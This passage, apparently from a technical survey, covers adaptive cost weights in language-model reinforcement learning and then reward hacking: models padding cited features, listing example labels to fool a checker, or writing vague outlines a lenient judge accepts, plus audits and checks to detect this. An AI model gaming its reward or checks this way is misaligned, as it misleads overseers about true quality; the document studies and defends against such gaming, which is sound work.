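The loss equals the limit when the multiplier is 2.5. The multiplier overshoots this value and then approaches it. With η at 100, it would instead go from 1.5 to 8.6, 4.9, 2.0, 4.4 and 1.7, and never settle.

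In the example, the controller adapts fully between updates, but a real policy changes only slightly at each step. While the loss is under the limit, λ keeps falling, even if it is already low enough that the policy will later exceed the limit. λ starts to rise only once the loss is too high, and it then takes time to recover. Noise in the measured loss also makes λ fluctuate randomly.

A limit is easier to choose than a weight because it describes the result. A developer can decide to give up at most one point of accuracy without knowing how quickly accuracy falls as answers get shorter, but needs to know this to choose the right weight. Suppose a second controller loses half as much quality for any given saving. With λ fixed at 2.5, it would save 0.4 and lose 0.08, twice the limit. The update would raise λ to about 3.5, where the controller saves 0.28 and loses 0.04.

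The update can also produce average savings that no fixed weight would produce. In the earlier example, where the best setting jumped from no skipping to heavy skipping at a ratio of 1.25, λ would hover around 1.25 while the policy moved back and forth between the two settings. The average over training could meet the limit, but the final policy might skip heavily or not at all.

### A length penalty that follows accuracy

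Su and Cardie (2025), in *Thinking Fast and Right*, applied this kind of feedback to the length of reasoning. Their reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus λ × (length in tokens) in both cases. After each step,

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (accuracy − reference accuracy))

Here λ multiplies the cost, so it rises when the model's accuracy is above the target. The exact Lagrangian update would adjust the weight on quality instead, but both updates depend on the gap between measured quality and the target.

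They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model using GRPO with four answers per question. The reference was 0.62, the model's accuracy on the first training batch, and both η and the starting λ were 0.001. At that λ, a correct answer 1,000 tokens longer than a wrong one gets no more reward, which is a heavy penalty given that answers averaged about 5,000 tokens at the start.

With a fixed λ, accuracy and length both dropped sharply after about 100 steps. The adaptive λ rose for about 50 steps, fell to zero by about step 100 and stayed close to zero. Answers to the training questions settled at 1,500 to 2,000 tokens. After 420 steps, the model used less than half the original model's tokens on five maths benchmarks and lost less than four points of accuracy.

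The two versions behaved similarly for the first 100 steps, so much of the benefit is that the developer doesn't have to stop training at the right moment. Su and Cardie also report that the adaptive version was more accurate at a given length on nearly all the benchmarks.

The developer still has to choose the reference and the step size, and a bad choice of either can ruin the result:

| Change from the main settings | Result |
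|---|---|
| Reference raised to 0.70 | λ reaches zero within 10 steps, and answers stay fairly long |
| Reference lowered to 0.50 | λ climbs until about step 120, and the model collapses |
| η cut to 0.0001 | λ falls too slowly once accuracy drops, and the model collapses |
| η raised to 0.01 | λ swings sharply and answers shorten more slowly, but the model doesn't collapse |

Su and Cardie suggest that λ should be able to fall to zero within about ten steps of a drop in accuracy. For a tolerated drop of 0.1, this means setting η equal to the starting λ, because each step then removes a tenth of the starting λ. A larger value for both shortens answers faster but makes λ less stable.

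A weakness of this rule is that λ can build up while accuracy is above the reference and then take many steps to fall. In the run with the reference at 0.50, accuracy started about 12 points above it. If that gap had closed steadily over 120 steps, λ would have reached about 0.008, and a ten-point shortfall would then have needed about 80 steps to bring λ back to zero. A ceiling on λ would prevent this.

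The reference is also easy to get wrong. An accuracy of 0.62 measured on 64 answers has a standard error of about 6 points, and the two references that gave poor results were only 8 and 12 points away. Measuring the original model on a larger sample before training would reduce this error and take little compute.

GRPO further limits what a gradual adjustment can do. When all four answers in a group are right or all four are wrong, λ cancels, so lowering it doesn't reduce the pressure to be brief unless it reaches essentially zero. If the model had a 62% chance of answering each question correctly, about 17% of groups would be like this, and the share would be higher if some questions were easier than others. This may be why the model collapsed when λ fell slowly but not when it swung sharply and often hit zero.

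### A bonus that backs off

The researchers behind *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, who blame collapse on length terms for wrong answers, propose a reward called ACOER that gives wrong answers no length term at all. Leaving out a constant reward for correct formatting, a wrong answer earns 0 and a correct one earns

1 + b × log(1 + 5 × (1 − length/budget)) / log 6

An answer at half the budget gets 70% of the largest possible bonus, and an answer exactly at the budget gets none. Two quantities adjust during training:

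- The budget is 85% of a moving average of correct answers' lengths, but at least 512 tokens.
- The bonus weight b starts at 0.02. After a 200-step warm-up, it grows by 2% per update unless average accuracy has fallen by two points or more over the last 100 steps, in which case it shrinks by 5%. It always stays between 0.01 and 0.5.

The printed formula is incomplete because its logarithm is undefined when an answer is 20% or more over the budget. The budget is below the average length, so this affects every correct answer at least 2% longer than average. The software presumably gives such answers a fixed bonus, perhaps zero.

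The researchers tested ACOER in the same 1,200-step setup as their earlier runs. The table compares it with training on correctness alone, measured at step 1,000, and with the one run that avoided collapse with a fixed bonus weight of 0.3.

| Benchmark | Before training | Correctness only | Fixed bonus | ACOER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 88.8%, 5,553 tokens | 88.8%, 4,091 | 84.4%, 2,255 | 88.4%, 2,134 |
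| MATH-Hard | 76.4%, 7,958 tokens | 77.6%, 6,277 | 70.9%, 4,149 | 78.1%, 3,509 |
| AIME 2025 | 30.0%, 13,298 tokens | 33.3%, 11,836 | 10.0%, 8,191 | 36.7%, 8,922 |
| OlympiadBench | 55.3%, 9,579 tokens | 56.2%, 7,982 | 33.2%, 4,767 | 55.3%, 5,177 |

ACOER cut tokens by 62% on MATH-500, 56% on MATH-Hard, 46% on OlympiadBench and 33% on AIME, so the paper's headline figure of over 60% applies only to MATH-500. The accuracy gain on AIME is two problems out of 30, and the paper reports that the accuracy gains over correctness-only training are not statistically significant. On the hardest MATH-500 problems, accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%.

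The comparison with the fixed bonus is more impressive. The fixed version seemed to do only slight harm on MATH-500, but on OlympiadBench it scored 22 points below ACOER while using nearly as many tokens.

However, ACOER's results come from a single training run. The fixed bonus was tested in two runs, and one collapsed. If ACOER also collapsed half the time, a single run would have an even chance of looking stable. The results also don't separate the effect of the moving budget from that of the adjustable weight. The method has 12 settings of its own, and the researchers have not tested their influence.

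The back-off rule compares accuracy with its level 100 steps earlier, not with the original model's, so a steady decline of 1.9 points per 100 steps would never trigger it and could total 19 points over 1,000 steps. Backing off also never brings b to zero, so it doesn't ease the pressure in groups where every answer is correct and earns some bonus. The RecGPT shopping model gives little further evidence for adaptive weights, since its automatic λ raised quality by only half a point.

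### Several quality scores, each with its own level

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from models of people's preferences. Developers of chat models often combine several of these reward models, such as one for helpfulness and one for safety, which may favour opposite answers. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) studies such combinations.

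Each reward model is a useful guide only up to some score, called its proxy point. Beyond it, higher scores go with worse human ratings. Suppose a developer trains a summarizer on a coverage score and asks people to rate the summaries. The average rating rises from 6.0 to 7.1 as coverage goes from 0.5 to 0.7, then falls to 5.2 by 0.9. The proxy point is then around 0.7.

With a single component, the developer could stop training at its proxy point. With several, the proxy points usually come at different times. If coverage reaches its proxy point at step 300 and fluency at step 900, stopping at 300 leaves fluency undertrained, while stopping at 900 overoptimizes coverage. Adding the components into one reward also hides which of them caused an increase in the total.

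Moskovitz and colleagues instead turn the proxy points into constraints, each with its own multiplier. In the version that *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes, the main objective is to stay close to the starting model, subject to the reward models reaching their targets. For coverage and fluency, training maximizes

−(KL divergence from the starting model) + λ₁ × (coverage − its proxy point) + λ₂ × (fluency − its proxy point)

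The multipliers follow the earlier rule, with the sign adjusted because these scores measure quality, not loss:

new λ₁ = λ₁ − η × (coverage − its proxy point)

While coverage is below 0.7, λ₁ grows and training pushes coverage up. Above 0.7, λ₁ shrinks, and the pull towards the starting model has more influence. If the software allows negative multipliers, the reward can also penalize coverage that stays too high. Fluency has its own multiplier, so it can keep improving after coverage has reached its target.

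The simplest way to find a proxy point is to train past it. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* trains agents on its reward model without a KL term and plots their scores against those of a "gold" model that stands in for human judgement. Moskovitz and colleagues found that correlations between reward models significantly affect where the proxy points lie, so a developer using several components has to consider them together. They also offer a gradient-free search that adjusts the targets within a single run, trying different values and moving towards those that give better results.

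Both approaches need some access to the true measure, or at least to a better stand-in. Coverage alone can't show when summaries have started to get worse, because 0.9 always counts as better than 0.7. But finding the target takes far fewer judgements than supplying the reward. Rating 100 outputs from each of 20 checkpoints takes 2,000 judgements, whereas 1,000 training steps with 256 outputs each require 256,000 rewards.

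A cost-saving reward could use the same method, maximizing the saving while constraining each quality score to a reliable level. The capped fluency score in *Keep it Simple* has a similar purpose but doesn't need a multiplier.

### Pricing time by what it could earn

Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, set the price of a cost without a quality limit. They train agents that write machine-learning scripts and then run them, which may take seconds or many minutes. A script's reward is

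score − ρ × running time

where ρ is the reward rate, an estimate of the score that the agent can currently earn per second. This charges each script for what the agent could have earned in the same time. As the agent improves, ρ rises and slow scripts become less attractive.

One of their simulated tests includes four options with the average rewards and times below. The last four columns show the reward left after subtracting a penalty for time, at different penalty rates.

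| Option | Reward | Time | Rate | Price 0 | Price 0.30 | Price 0.475 | Price 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.025 | 0 |
| Decoy | 0.57 | 1.2 | 0.475 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0 | −0.03 |
| Trap | 0.90 | 3.0 | 0.300 | 0.90 | 0 | −0.525 | −0.60 |
| Fast | 0.21 | 0.6 | 0.350 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.075 | −0.09 |

When the weight on time is zero, the slow trap scores highest. It earns 0.30 per unit of time, which becomes the new weight. At that weight the decoy scores highest by a narrow margin, which raises the weight to 0.475. The best option then scores highest, and at a weight of 0.50 no alternative beats it. Tian and Yang prove that this process finds the highest rate in a simplified setting where choices don't affect later ones and the estimates are exact. In training, they estimate the rate from past scripts and use the 95th percentile of its plausible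 values.

The method was compared with ordinary reinforcement learning on 22 machine-learning competitions from MLE-Bench, using a 4-billion-parameter model and three repetitions per task. For the same total running time, the new method's scores were 19.2% higher on average, excluding the tasks with the largest and smallest improvements. On one task, identifying the author of a passage, an ordinary agent's script took 13 seconds and had a prediction error (log loss) of 0.727, while the new method's script took 5 seconds and had an error of 0.469. But the ordinary agents' reward included no penalty for time, so this comparison supports penalizing time in some way, but not setting the penalty's weight automatically.

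Tian and Yang compare their method with a fixed weight only in their NanoGPT experiment, where the task is to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible. The baseline treated each 0.001 reduction in loss as worth 20 seconds and gave no credit for reductions below 3.25. At the end of the same time budget, the new method's loss was 85.7% further below 3.28 than the baseline's. The difference in loss may be tiny, because final losses of 3.267 and 3.273 would give the same percentage. Each method had only two runs of ten training steps, and they tested only one fixed weight, so a better-chosen one might have done as well.

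The method also kept some hand-set weights in this experiment. The reward included a bonus of 5 for reaching a loss of 3.28, plus 100 per unit of loss below that. If a script reaches 3.28 in 600 seconds, ρ is about 0.011 per second, and a further reduction of 0.001 is worth about nine seconds of running time. Changing the coefficient of 100 would change that number of seconds almost in proportion.

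Tian and Yang also had to close a loophole in how failed scripts were scored. If a crash scored 0 and the time penalty covered only the time used, a script that crashed on its first line would get a reward close to 0, while many real attempts would get negative rewards. They therefore subtract 10 for every failure and set its time penalty as if the script had run for the full time limit.

A similar problem remains, at least in principle, for scripts that run successfully. If a guessing script scores 0.5 in one second and a good script scores 0.9 in 60 seconds, the guessing script's score per second is more than 30 times higher. Accuracy per thousand tokens has the same flaw. The higher scores in the experiments suggest that agents didn't settle on guessing, but subtracting the score of a trivial script from every reward would remove the incentive to guess.

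### Meeting the limit by gaming the measure

A constraint applies only to measured quality. In the earlier example of a 200-token maths solution, getting the decisive digit wrong raised the average NLL by 0.0055. A limit of 0.04 would allow seven errors of that size, and while the rise stayed below the limit, the update would shift the weight further towards saving.

Adaptive weights can make gaming worse. Suppose a lenient judge measures accuracy in Su and Cardie's method, and the policy learns to write vague outlines that the judge accepts. Measured accuracy rises from 0.62 to 0.72 while real accuracy falls. With η at 0.001, λ then grows by 0.0001 per step, from 0.001 to 0.011 in 100 steps, whereas a fixed λ would have stayed at 0.001. The larger λ pushes the policy towards even shorter outlines.

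Proxy points protect only partly, because they may not hold for policies other than the ones on which the developer measured them. A summarizer that reached a coverage of 0.7 by writing good summaries may later reach the same score by listing keywords. The multiplier would not change, because the score is still on target, so the developer has to check the target again on the final policy.

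## How can gaming of the quality measure be detected and limited?

### When is a proxy safe to optimize?

Reward shapes and adaptive weights can't protect a model from a faulty quality measure, so it would help to know which measures are safe to optimize. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a proxy as unhackable if no change of policy can raise the average proxy reward while lowering the average true reward. This definition is strict, because a single pair of policies that violates it makes the proxy hackable.

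Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the proxy gives a reward of 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen. Whenever one set of rooms gets a higher reward than another under this proxy, it is worth at least as much to the owner, so the proxy is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone gets a higher reward than cleaning the other two rooms, but is worth 1 to the owner instead of 2.

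The safe proxy stops being safe once the robot can choose at random. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time, which earns a proxy reward of 0.5 and is worth 1.5 to the owner. If it stops cleaning the kitchen and cleans the attic 60% of the time, the proxy reward rises to 0.6 and the value to the owner falls to 0.6.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Over all stochastic policies, two rewards that rank policies differently can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, and a constant reward provides no training signal. This follows because a policy's average reward is linear in how often it takes each action, with each frequency multiplied by that action's reward and the results summed. Unless the proxy is the true reward on another scale, training can shift these frequencies in a way that raises one average reward and lowers the other.

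Even a proxy that ranks individual answers correctly can fail in this way. Suppose a good answer is worth 1, a fair one 0.6 and a bad one 0, and the proxy scores them 1, 0.5 and 0. A policy that always gives fair answers has a true value of 0.6 and a proxy reward of 0.5. A policy that gives good answers 55% of the time and bad ones otherwise scores 0.55 on both, so training on the proxy would favor the second policy even though its true value is lower.

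With a finite set of policies, however, some useful unhackable proxy always exists, as the robot with fixed choices illustrates, but a developer's own proxy may not be one. Restricting the set to policies that already score well on the proxy doesn't help either.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is also very demanding. A measure fails it if any harmful change exists, even one that training would never find or that would do little damage. They cite experiments by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt in which optimizing hand-made proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings. So the theorem rules out a general guarantee for an imperfect measure, but it doesn't show how far training can optimize a particular measure before hacking starts.

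### Over-optimization curves

True quality often rises with the proxy for a while and then falls, as with the proxy points in constrained RLHF. Lambert calls this over-optimization and describes research, including work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, that plots performance against the KL divergence from the starting model. Plotting it this way makes it easier to compare runs of different speeds.

In one experiment that Lambert describes, researchers split a set of human preferences in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained a policy against one of the two models. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model no longer carried over to the other. This method requires only one extra reward model, but it can detect only errors that the two models don't share. If the labelers in both halves preferred long answers, both models would give long answers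 higher scores.

The decline can also be sudden. Skalse and colleagues point to experiments in which the proxy and true rewards rose together until the true reward abruptly collapsed. A developer who sees steady gains in both therefore can't assume that they will continue with more training.

A program that replaces a learned judge can also be gamed. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, describe models that had to infer a general rule from labeled examples. The checking program tested only whether the response labeled the given examples correctly. Models often listed each example's label instead of stating a rule, and the program accepted these responses.

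### A search agent whose score hid a decline

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports a case with a cost term in the reward. A 4-billion-parameter model learned to answer questions by searching for text. Its reward was a weighted sum of five parts:

- F1, a score from 0 to 1 for the overlap between the answer and the reference answer
- a bonus for grounding, meaning that the answer's words appeared in the retrieved text
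- penalties for the number of searches, for repeated searches and for malformed search commands

Verma separately measured exact match, the share of held-out questions on which the answer matched the reference.

| Step | Training score | Exact match | Other observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | rising | 26.8% | grounding improving |
| 1,000 | about 0.50 | 19.9% | grounding about 88%, about one search |
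| 1,302 | collapsed | poor | outputs far too long |
| 1,416 | collapsed again | – | after a rerun with twice the length limit |

According to Verma, the agent earned the easier parts of the reward without getting more answers right. This can't be seen from the total alone, because a score of 0.50 could come from an F1 of 0.50 and nothing from the other parts, or from an F1 of 0.30 plus 0.20 for grounding. Logging the five parts separately would distinguish these cases.

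Verma also says that the agent learned to "search a lot", but the table shows about one search at step 1,000, which is more consistent with the penalties on searching. The agent may have learned to search little and ground its answers well while becoming worse at finding the right one. One would expect this failure from an additive reward with a cost term.

The strength of the evidence for the decline depends on the number of test questions. With 500 questions at each step, a fall from 26.8% to 19.9% is about 2.6 standard errors. With 36, the number Verma used in some early tests, it would be only 0.7. Verma also reports averages of 30.8% and 23.1% from two evaluations of the agent's best later version, each with 500 questions per dataset. The unexplained gap between them is larger than the decline, so the case is a good illustration but weak as a measurement.

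Verma's remedy is to multiply the other four parts of the reward by F1 × σ(F1), where σ is the sigmoid function. This multiplier is 0 when F1 is 0, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 when F1 is 1, so a completely wrong answer earns nothing for being well grounded. In Verma's comparison, a run without the multiplier did not collapse but did worse.

### Training beside an exact checker

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) chose a task where they could score every training output for true quality, which most studies of gaming can't do. In this task, a small program allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and earlier violations. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so the researchers could compute exactly which features mattered to each decision.

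The model being trained explains a decision and cites the features behind it. Its true score combines precision (the share of cited features that mattered) with recall (the share of a sufficient set of reasons that the model cited). It then subtracts penalties for excessive length or stating the wrong decision. Arunkumar and colleagues then trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on faulty versions of this score. The exact checker scored every output during these runs but did not influence training.

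One faulty version, the sufficiency reward, depends only on whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision. Suppose three features matter. Citing only those three earns full marks for sufficiency and for the combined precision and recall score. Citing eight features, including those three, still earns full marks for sufficiency, but precision falls to 3/8 and the combined score to 0.55.

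The table shows results after 150 steps. The true score started at 0.731. Where two figures appear, they come from two runs.

| Reward used in training | Training reward at the end | True score at the end | Features cited, start → end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact checker | 0.93, 0.89 | 0.838, 0.905 | 5.3 → 3.9, 4.0 → 3.8 |
| Sufficiency | 1.00, 0.99 | 0.667, 0.639 | 6.0 → 7.5, 5.1 → 8.6 |
| Recall only | 1.00 | 0.692 | 6.1 → 7.4 |
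| Correct decision only | 1.00 | 0.714 | 6.2 → 4.6 |
| Random errors in 15% of features | 0.52, 0.35 | 0.678, 0.648 | 5.8 → 4.3, 3.9 → 4.5 |
| Outdated decision rules | 0.62, 0.46 | 0.875, 0.840 | 5.0 → 3.3, 4.1 → 4.5 |
| Language-model judge | 1.00 | 0.865 | 5.3 → 4.2 |

The policies trained on sufficiency or recall alone learned to pad their lists of features. On held-out cases, the first sufficiency run scored 0.940 on the reward it was trained on and 0.667 on the true reward. The reward for correct decisions failed because nearly every output already stated the right decision, so the rewards within each group were equal and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

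The level of the training reward is a very poor indicator of the outcome. It reached 1.00 both in the harmless run with the judge and in a harmful run with the sufficiency reward. The outdated rules gave low rewards, but they still mostly ranked better explanations above worse ones, and GRPO-style training relies mostly on that ranking.

Arunkumar and colleagues could partly predict these outcomes before training. They wrote test explanations of known quality and measured how often each faulty reward scored the worse of two explanations higher, counting ties as half an error. This selection error was 0.504 for the decision-only reward, which is about chance, and 0.208 for sufficiency. For the same selection error, rewards that scored explanations too high on average did about 2.3 times as much damage as rewards that scored them too low. A plausible reason is that training can move the policy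 toward explanations that score too high, while scores that are too low mostly waste effort.

The researchers fitted that relation after the original runs, so they repeated the experiment with other software and a second model. The true score again ended lower with the sufficiency reward than with the exact one in all ten comparisons, and by more than two standard errors in seven. But the loss was 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally, and none of the explanations they tested accounted for the difference. The audit is therefore better at identifying a dangerous reward than at predicting how much harm it will do. These results all come from one kind of task and from models of about 4 billion parameters.

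### When training favours accepted errors

Moya and colleagues work out the conditions for gaming when a checker accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. Let p be the share of outputs the checker accepts, and q the share of those that are wrong. The reward depends only on p, while real accuracy is p(1 − q). If p rises from 0.60 to 0.70 while q rises from 0.20 to 0.35, the reward rises but accuracy falls from 48% to 45.5%.

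Whether q rises depends on how the parameters connect different answers. Write s_G, s_H and s_N for the directions in parameter space that make correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers more probable. The share of accepted errors grows when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q × |s_H − s_G|² > 0

The first term is positive if the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct answers. This happens, for example, if answers that look complete are easier to produce when wrong. The second term is never negative, and it grows with q because common errors contribute more to each update.

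Suppose the first term is −0.3 and the squared distance in the second is 1. Accepted errors then become less common if they make up less than 30% of accepted answers, and more common if they make up more. Real training also changes both terms, but the researchers' simulations show a similar dependence on the starting point. Accuracy rose when accepted errors started at 10%, rose and then fell when they started at 30%, and fell throughout when they started at 50%.

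They then prove that the training record alone can't show whether gaming is happening. They compare two worlds with the same checker, model and outputs, where every accepted answer is correct in one but some are wrong in the other. The checker returns the same rewards in both, so training produces the same record. A monitor that has no other information about correctness must therefore give the same verdict in both worlds.

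Logs are still useful when combined with outside knowledge. Arunkumar and colleagues' logs showed the number of cited features rising, which revealed the padding because the researchers already knew that irrelevant features were bad. Someone reading an output also brings outside knowledge. A detector built only from the checker's own rewards can't work.

### A sequence of checks

The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* describes several such outside checks for its shopping-query model. They can be ordered from those a developer can run constantly to those that need people.

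The team keeps a final test out of training and doesn't use it to tune the reward or the length budget. It also tracks word overlap with the shopper's actual query and how often the policy repeats popular queries. A rise in popular queries can show that the policy has learned to give every shopper the same safe answer.

A held-out measure becomes less reliable each time a developer uses it to choose a checkpoint, because the best score is partly luck. One of Verma's checkpoints scored 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions but 55.6% on 500. Developers can avoid this problem by using one set of questions to choose the checkpoint and another to report its accuracy.

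**Splitting quality into dimensions can help limit gaming.** The RecGPT judge gives seven scores and combines them into three, for grounding in the shopper's behaviour, logical validity and language. The first two also act as gates. A query that scored 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 on the three would pass a threshold of 0.6 on the average alone, even though little in the shopper's behaviour supports it. A gate on grounding would reject it despite its high language score.

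**Developers can hide the cost from the judge.** The RecGPT judge doesn't see the rationale's length, so it can't favour a query because its rationale is long or short. The length is easy to hide because the rationale is separate from the query. A judge of a whole essay can see how long it is, so the developer would have to compare essays of similar length instead.

The team also freezes the judge and its instructions during an experiment. If the judge's verdict is still unreadable after several attempts, the whole batch of rewards fails. Using a default score instead would be more convenient, but a policy could learn to write outputs that confuse the judge whenever the default was higher than the score it would otherwise get.

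The team tests the judge by replacing supported products with unsupported brands or specifications, swapping in popular generic queries, and adding irrelevant text in the correct format. A good judge should lower its score each time. The team rejects a candidate model if its judge score improves but it fails these independent checks. Arunkumar and colleagues' audit applies the same idea before training, when a faulty reward is still easy to replace.

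For a reward that favors shorter reasoning, useful attacks on the quality measure would include deleting a necessary step, replacing the reasoning with a stock phrase, and listing several possible answers. Listing several answers would test for the weakness in NOVER's measure, which can reward reasoning that mentions the reference answer without choosing it.

Before promoting a model, the RecGPT team has people compare pairs of queries and checks how often the judge accepts bad queries. The sample covers different kinds of requests, including those for rare products. The team separately reviews cases where the judge, the word-overlap scores and people disagree.

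Random samples alone can miss a rare exploit. If 1% of outputs contain one, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including it, and it takes about 300 to reach 95%. Reviewing outputs on which the automatic measures disagree finds some exploits faster, but it misses any that all the measures score too highly, so a developer needs both kinds of sample.

### Training on audit results

Human or exact checks can also correct the policy during training. Moya and colleagues tested this on a small language model that had to replace a string of digits according to given rules. The reward came from a faulty checker that tested only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct ending, so copying the hint earned full reward. After GRPO, 99.4% of the model's answers passed the checker, but only 2.2% were correct.

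The obvious response is to penalize the exploits that an audit finds. In the researchers' simulations, this at first made correct answers less probable too, because both kinds of answer depended on the same parameters. Their own method adjusts the penalty in three steps:

1. Find the parameter change that would reduce the audited errors.
2. Remove the part of that change that affects the checker's overall acceptance rate.
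3. Add the rest to the normal update.

For very small updates, the acceptance rate then rises as fast as before, so any probability the correction takes from accepted errors goes to correct answers. Accuracy on the digit task reached 97.2% with audits of every accepted answer and 95.2% with audits of a random quarter.

That result is impressive, but the conditions were favourable. The audits were always right, and the researchers had taught the model the one obvious exploit in advance. The number of audits would also be a problem in many real projects. A run of 1,000 steps with 256 outputs each could need up to 64,000 audits, even if only one output in four were audited. That many is reasonable if the audit is a slower program, such as a larger set of software tests, but not if it needs an expert.

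The method also assumes that the checker never rejects a correct answer. If it does, accuracy can fall even while accepted errors become rarer.

### Limits on optimization

**The KL term** can help limit gaming. According to Lambert, a stronger KL term reduces over-optimization at a given distance from the starting model, though training may take longer to reach that distance. But the term doesn't distinguish correct answers from errors that the quality measure accepts.

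With a KL term, the best policy keeps the original odds of two outputs relative to each other if they have the same reward. If a policy starts with 30% correct answers, 30% accepted errors and 40% rejected answers, a weak KL term raises both accuracy and the rate of accepted errors to nearly 50%.

A cost bonus can change that balance. If the accepted error is also shorter and earns 0.1 more reward, the formula multiplies its odds relative to the correct answer by e^2.5, or about 12, when κ is 0.04. The KL term therefore protects least against exploits that also lower cost.

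**Early stopping** is simple and often effective. Verma's agent, for example, was better at step 500 than at step 1,000. The method requires a held-out measure reliable enough to show the peak and taken often enough to catch it before a sudden fall. Verma found that the scores trailed changes in the model by about 50 to 100 steps, so a developer who waits to be certain of a decline may stop too late, though stopping at the first dip may be premature. Saving checkpoints regularly reduces this problem because the developer can train past the peak and then return to an earlier checkpoint.

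**Combining measures** helps when they have different weaknesses. Averaging the sufficiency and recall rewards would not have stopped the padding, because neither penalizes irrelevant features, but adding precision would have. Lambert lists groups of learned judges among the remedies, but judges trained on the same preferences may share the flaw that the policy exploits. Constrained RLHF, which holds each score near a chosen level, also depends on the scores having different weaknesses.

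**Penalizing known exploits** can remove a specific exploit, as the penalties in *The Summary Loop* did, but it doesn't fix the measure itself. In the sufficiency runs, a penalty on citing more than four features would have stopped the worst padding. But it would still have allowed one irrelevant feature beside three relevant ones, and it would have penalized explanations that needed five. A precision term addresses the cause of the padding because it lowers the reward for citing irrelevant features.

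### Safeguards after training

An operator can also prevent or catch some failures while the model is in use. With a layer-skipping model, the operator could require certain layers to always run, or reduce skipping around brackets and quotation marks, as in one FBS experiment. The operator could also check the output and rerun the request with every layer if the check fails.

The FBS timings of 532 milliseconds with skipping and 760 without give an estimate of how much time reruns add. If 10% of requests need a rerun, average latency is 532 + 0.10 × 760, or 608 milliseconds, so the saving drops from 30% to 20%. At a rerun rate of 30%, the saving disappears. Each rerun request takes 1,292 milliseconds, 70% longer than using the full model from the start, and the check itself adds more time.

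A rerun also needs a trigger. Code that doesn't parse is a clear one, but for open-ended text, the operator may have only the model's confidence. The RecGPT system uses complexity and confidence to decide when to pass a request from the phone to a larger model in the cloud. This helps with requests that are difficult for the small model, but a request stays on the phone when the small model is confident in a wrong answer.

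### Does shorter reasoning become harder to check?

Most rewards in this field score the final answer and the length of the reasoning, but not whether a person can follow the reasoning or whether it reflects the real basis for the answer. A length reward can therefore make the reasoning harder to follow and less faithful without changing the measured quality.

The clearest loss is the reasoning itself, which disappeared under the ungated length penalty in the RecGPT experiments. The better reward designs kept short rationales, but the version intended for phones writes none. Its designers keep rationales for auditing, but these come from the larger model that trains it, so someone investigating a bad query from the phone model would see only the query.

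However, shorter explanations aren't always less faithful. In Arunkumar and colleagues' task, faithfulness depended far more on what the reward measured than on length. The task allows a rare direct measurement of faithfulness, because the exact checker has a record of which features determined each decision. Explanations became shorter in 14 of the 15 original runs. In the two runs with the exact reward, they went from about 66 words to 52 while the true score rose from 0.731 to an average of 0.871. In the two sufficiency runs, they went from about 67 words to 58 while the true score fell to an average of 0.653.

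This evidence concerns short explanations of another program's decisions. A reasoning model's written reasoning is different because the model may depend on it to reach the answer, and an accurate explanation of a rule doesn't show that the model used that rule itself. The word counts come from runs that penalized length only beyond a limit, with no graded bonus for brevity. They show that a model can learn to be both brief and faithful when the reward checks for both, but not how strong a length reward could be before the model sacrificed one for the other.
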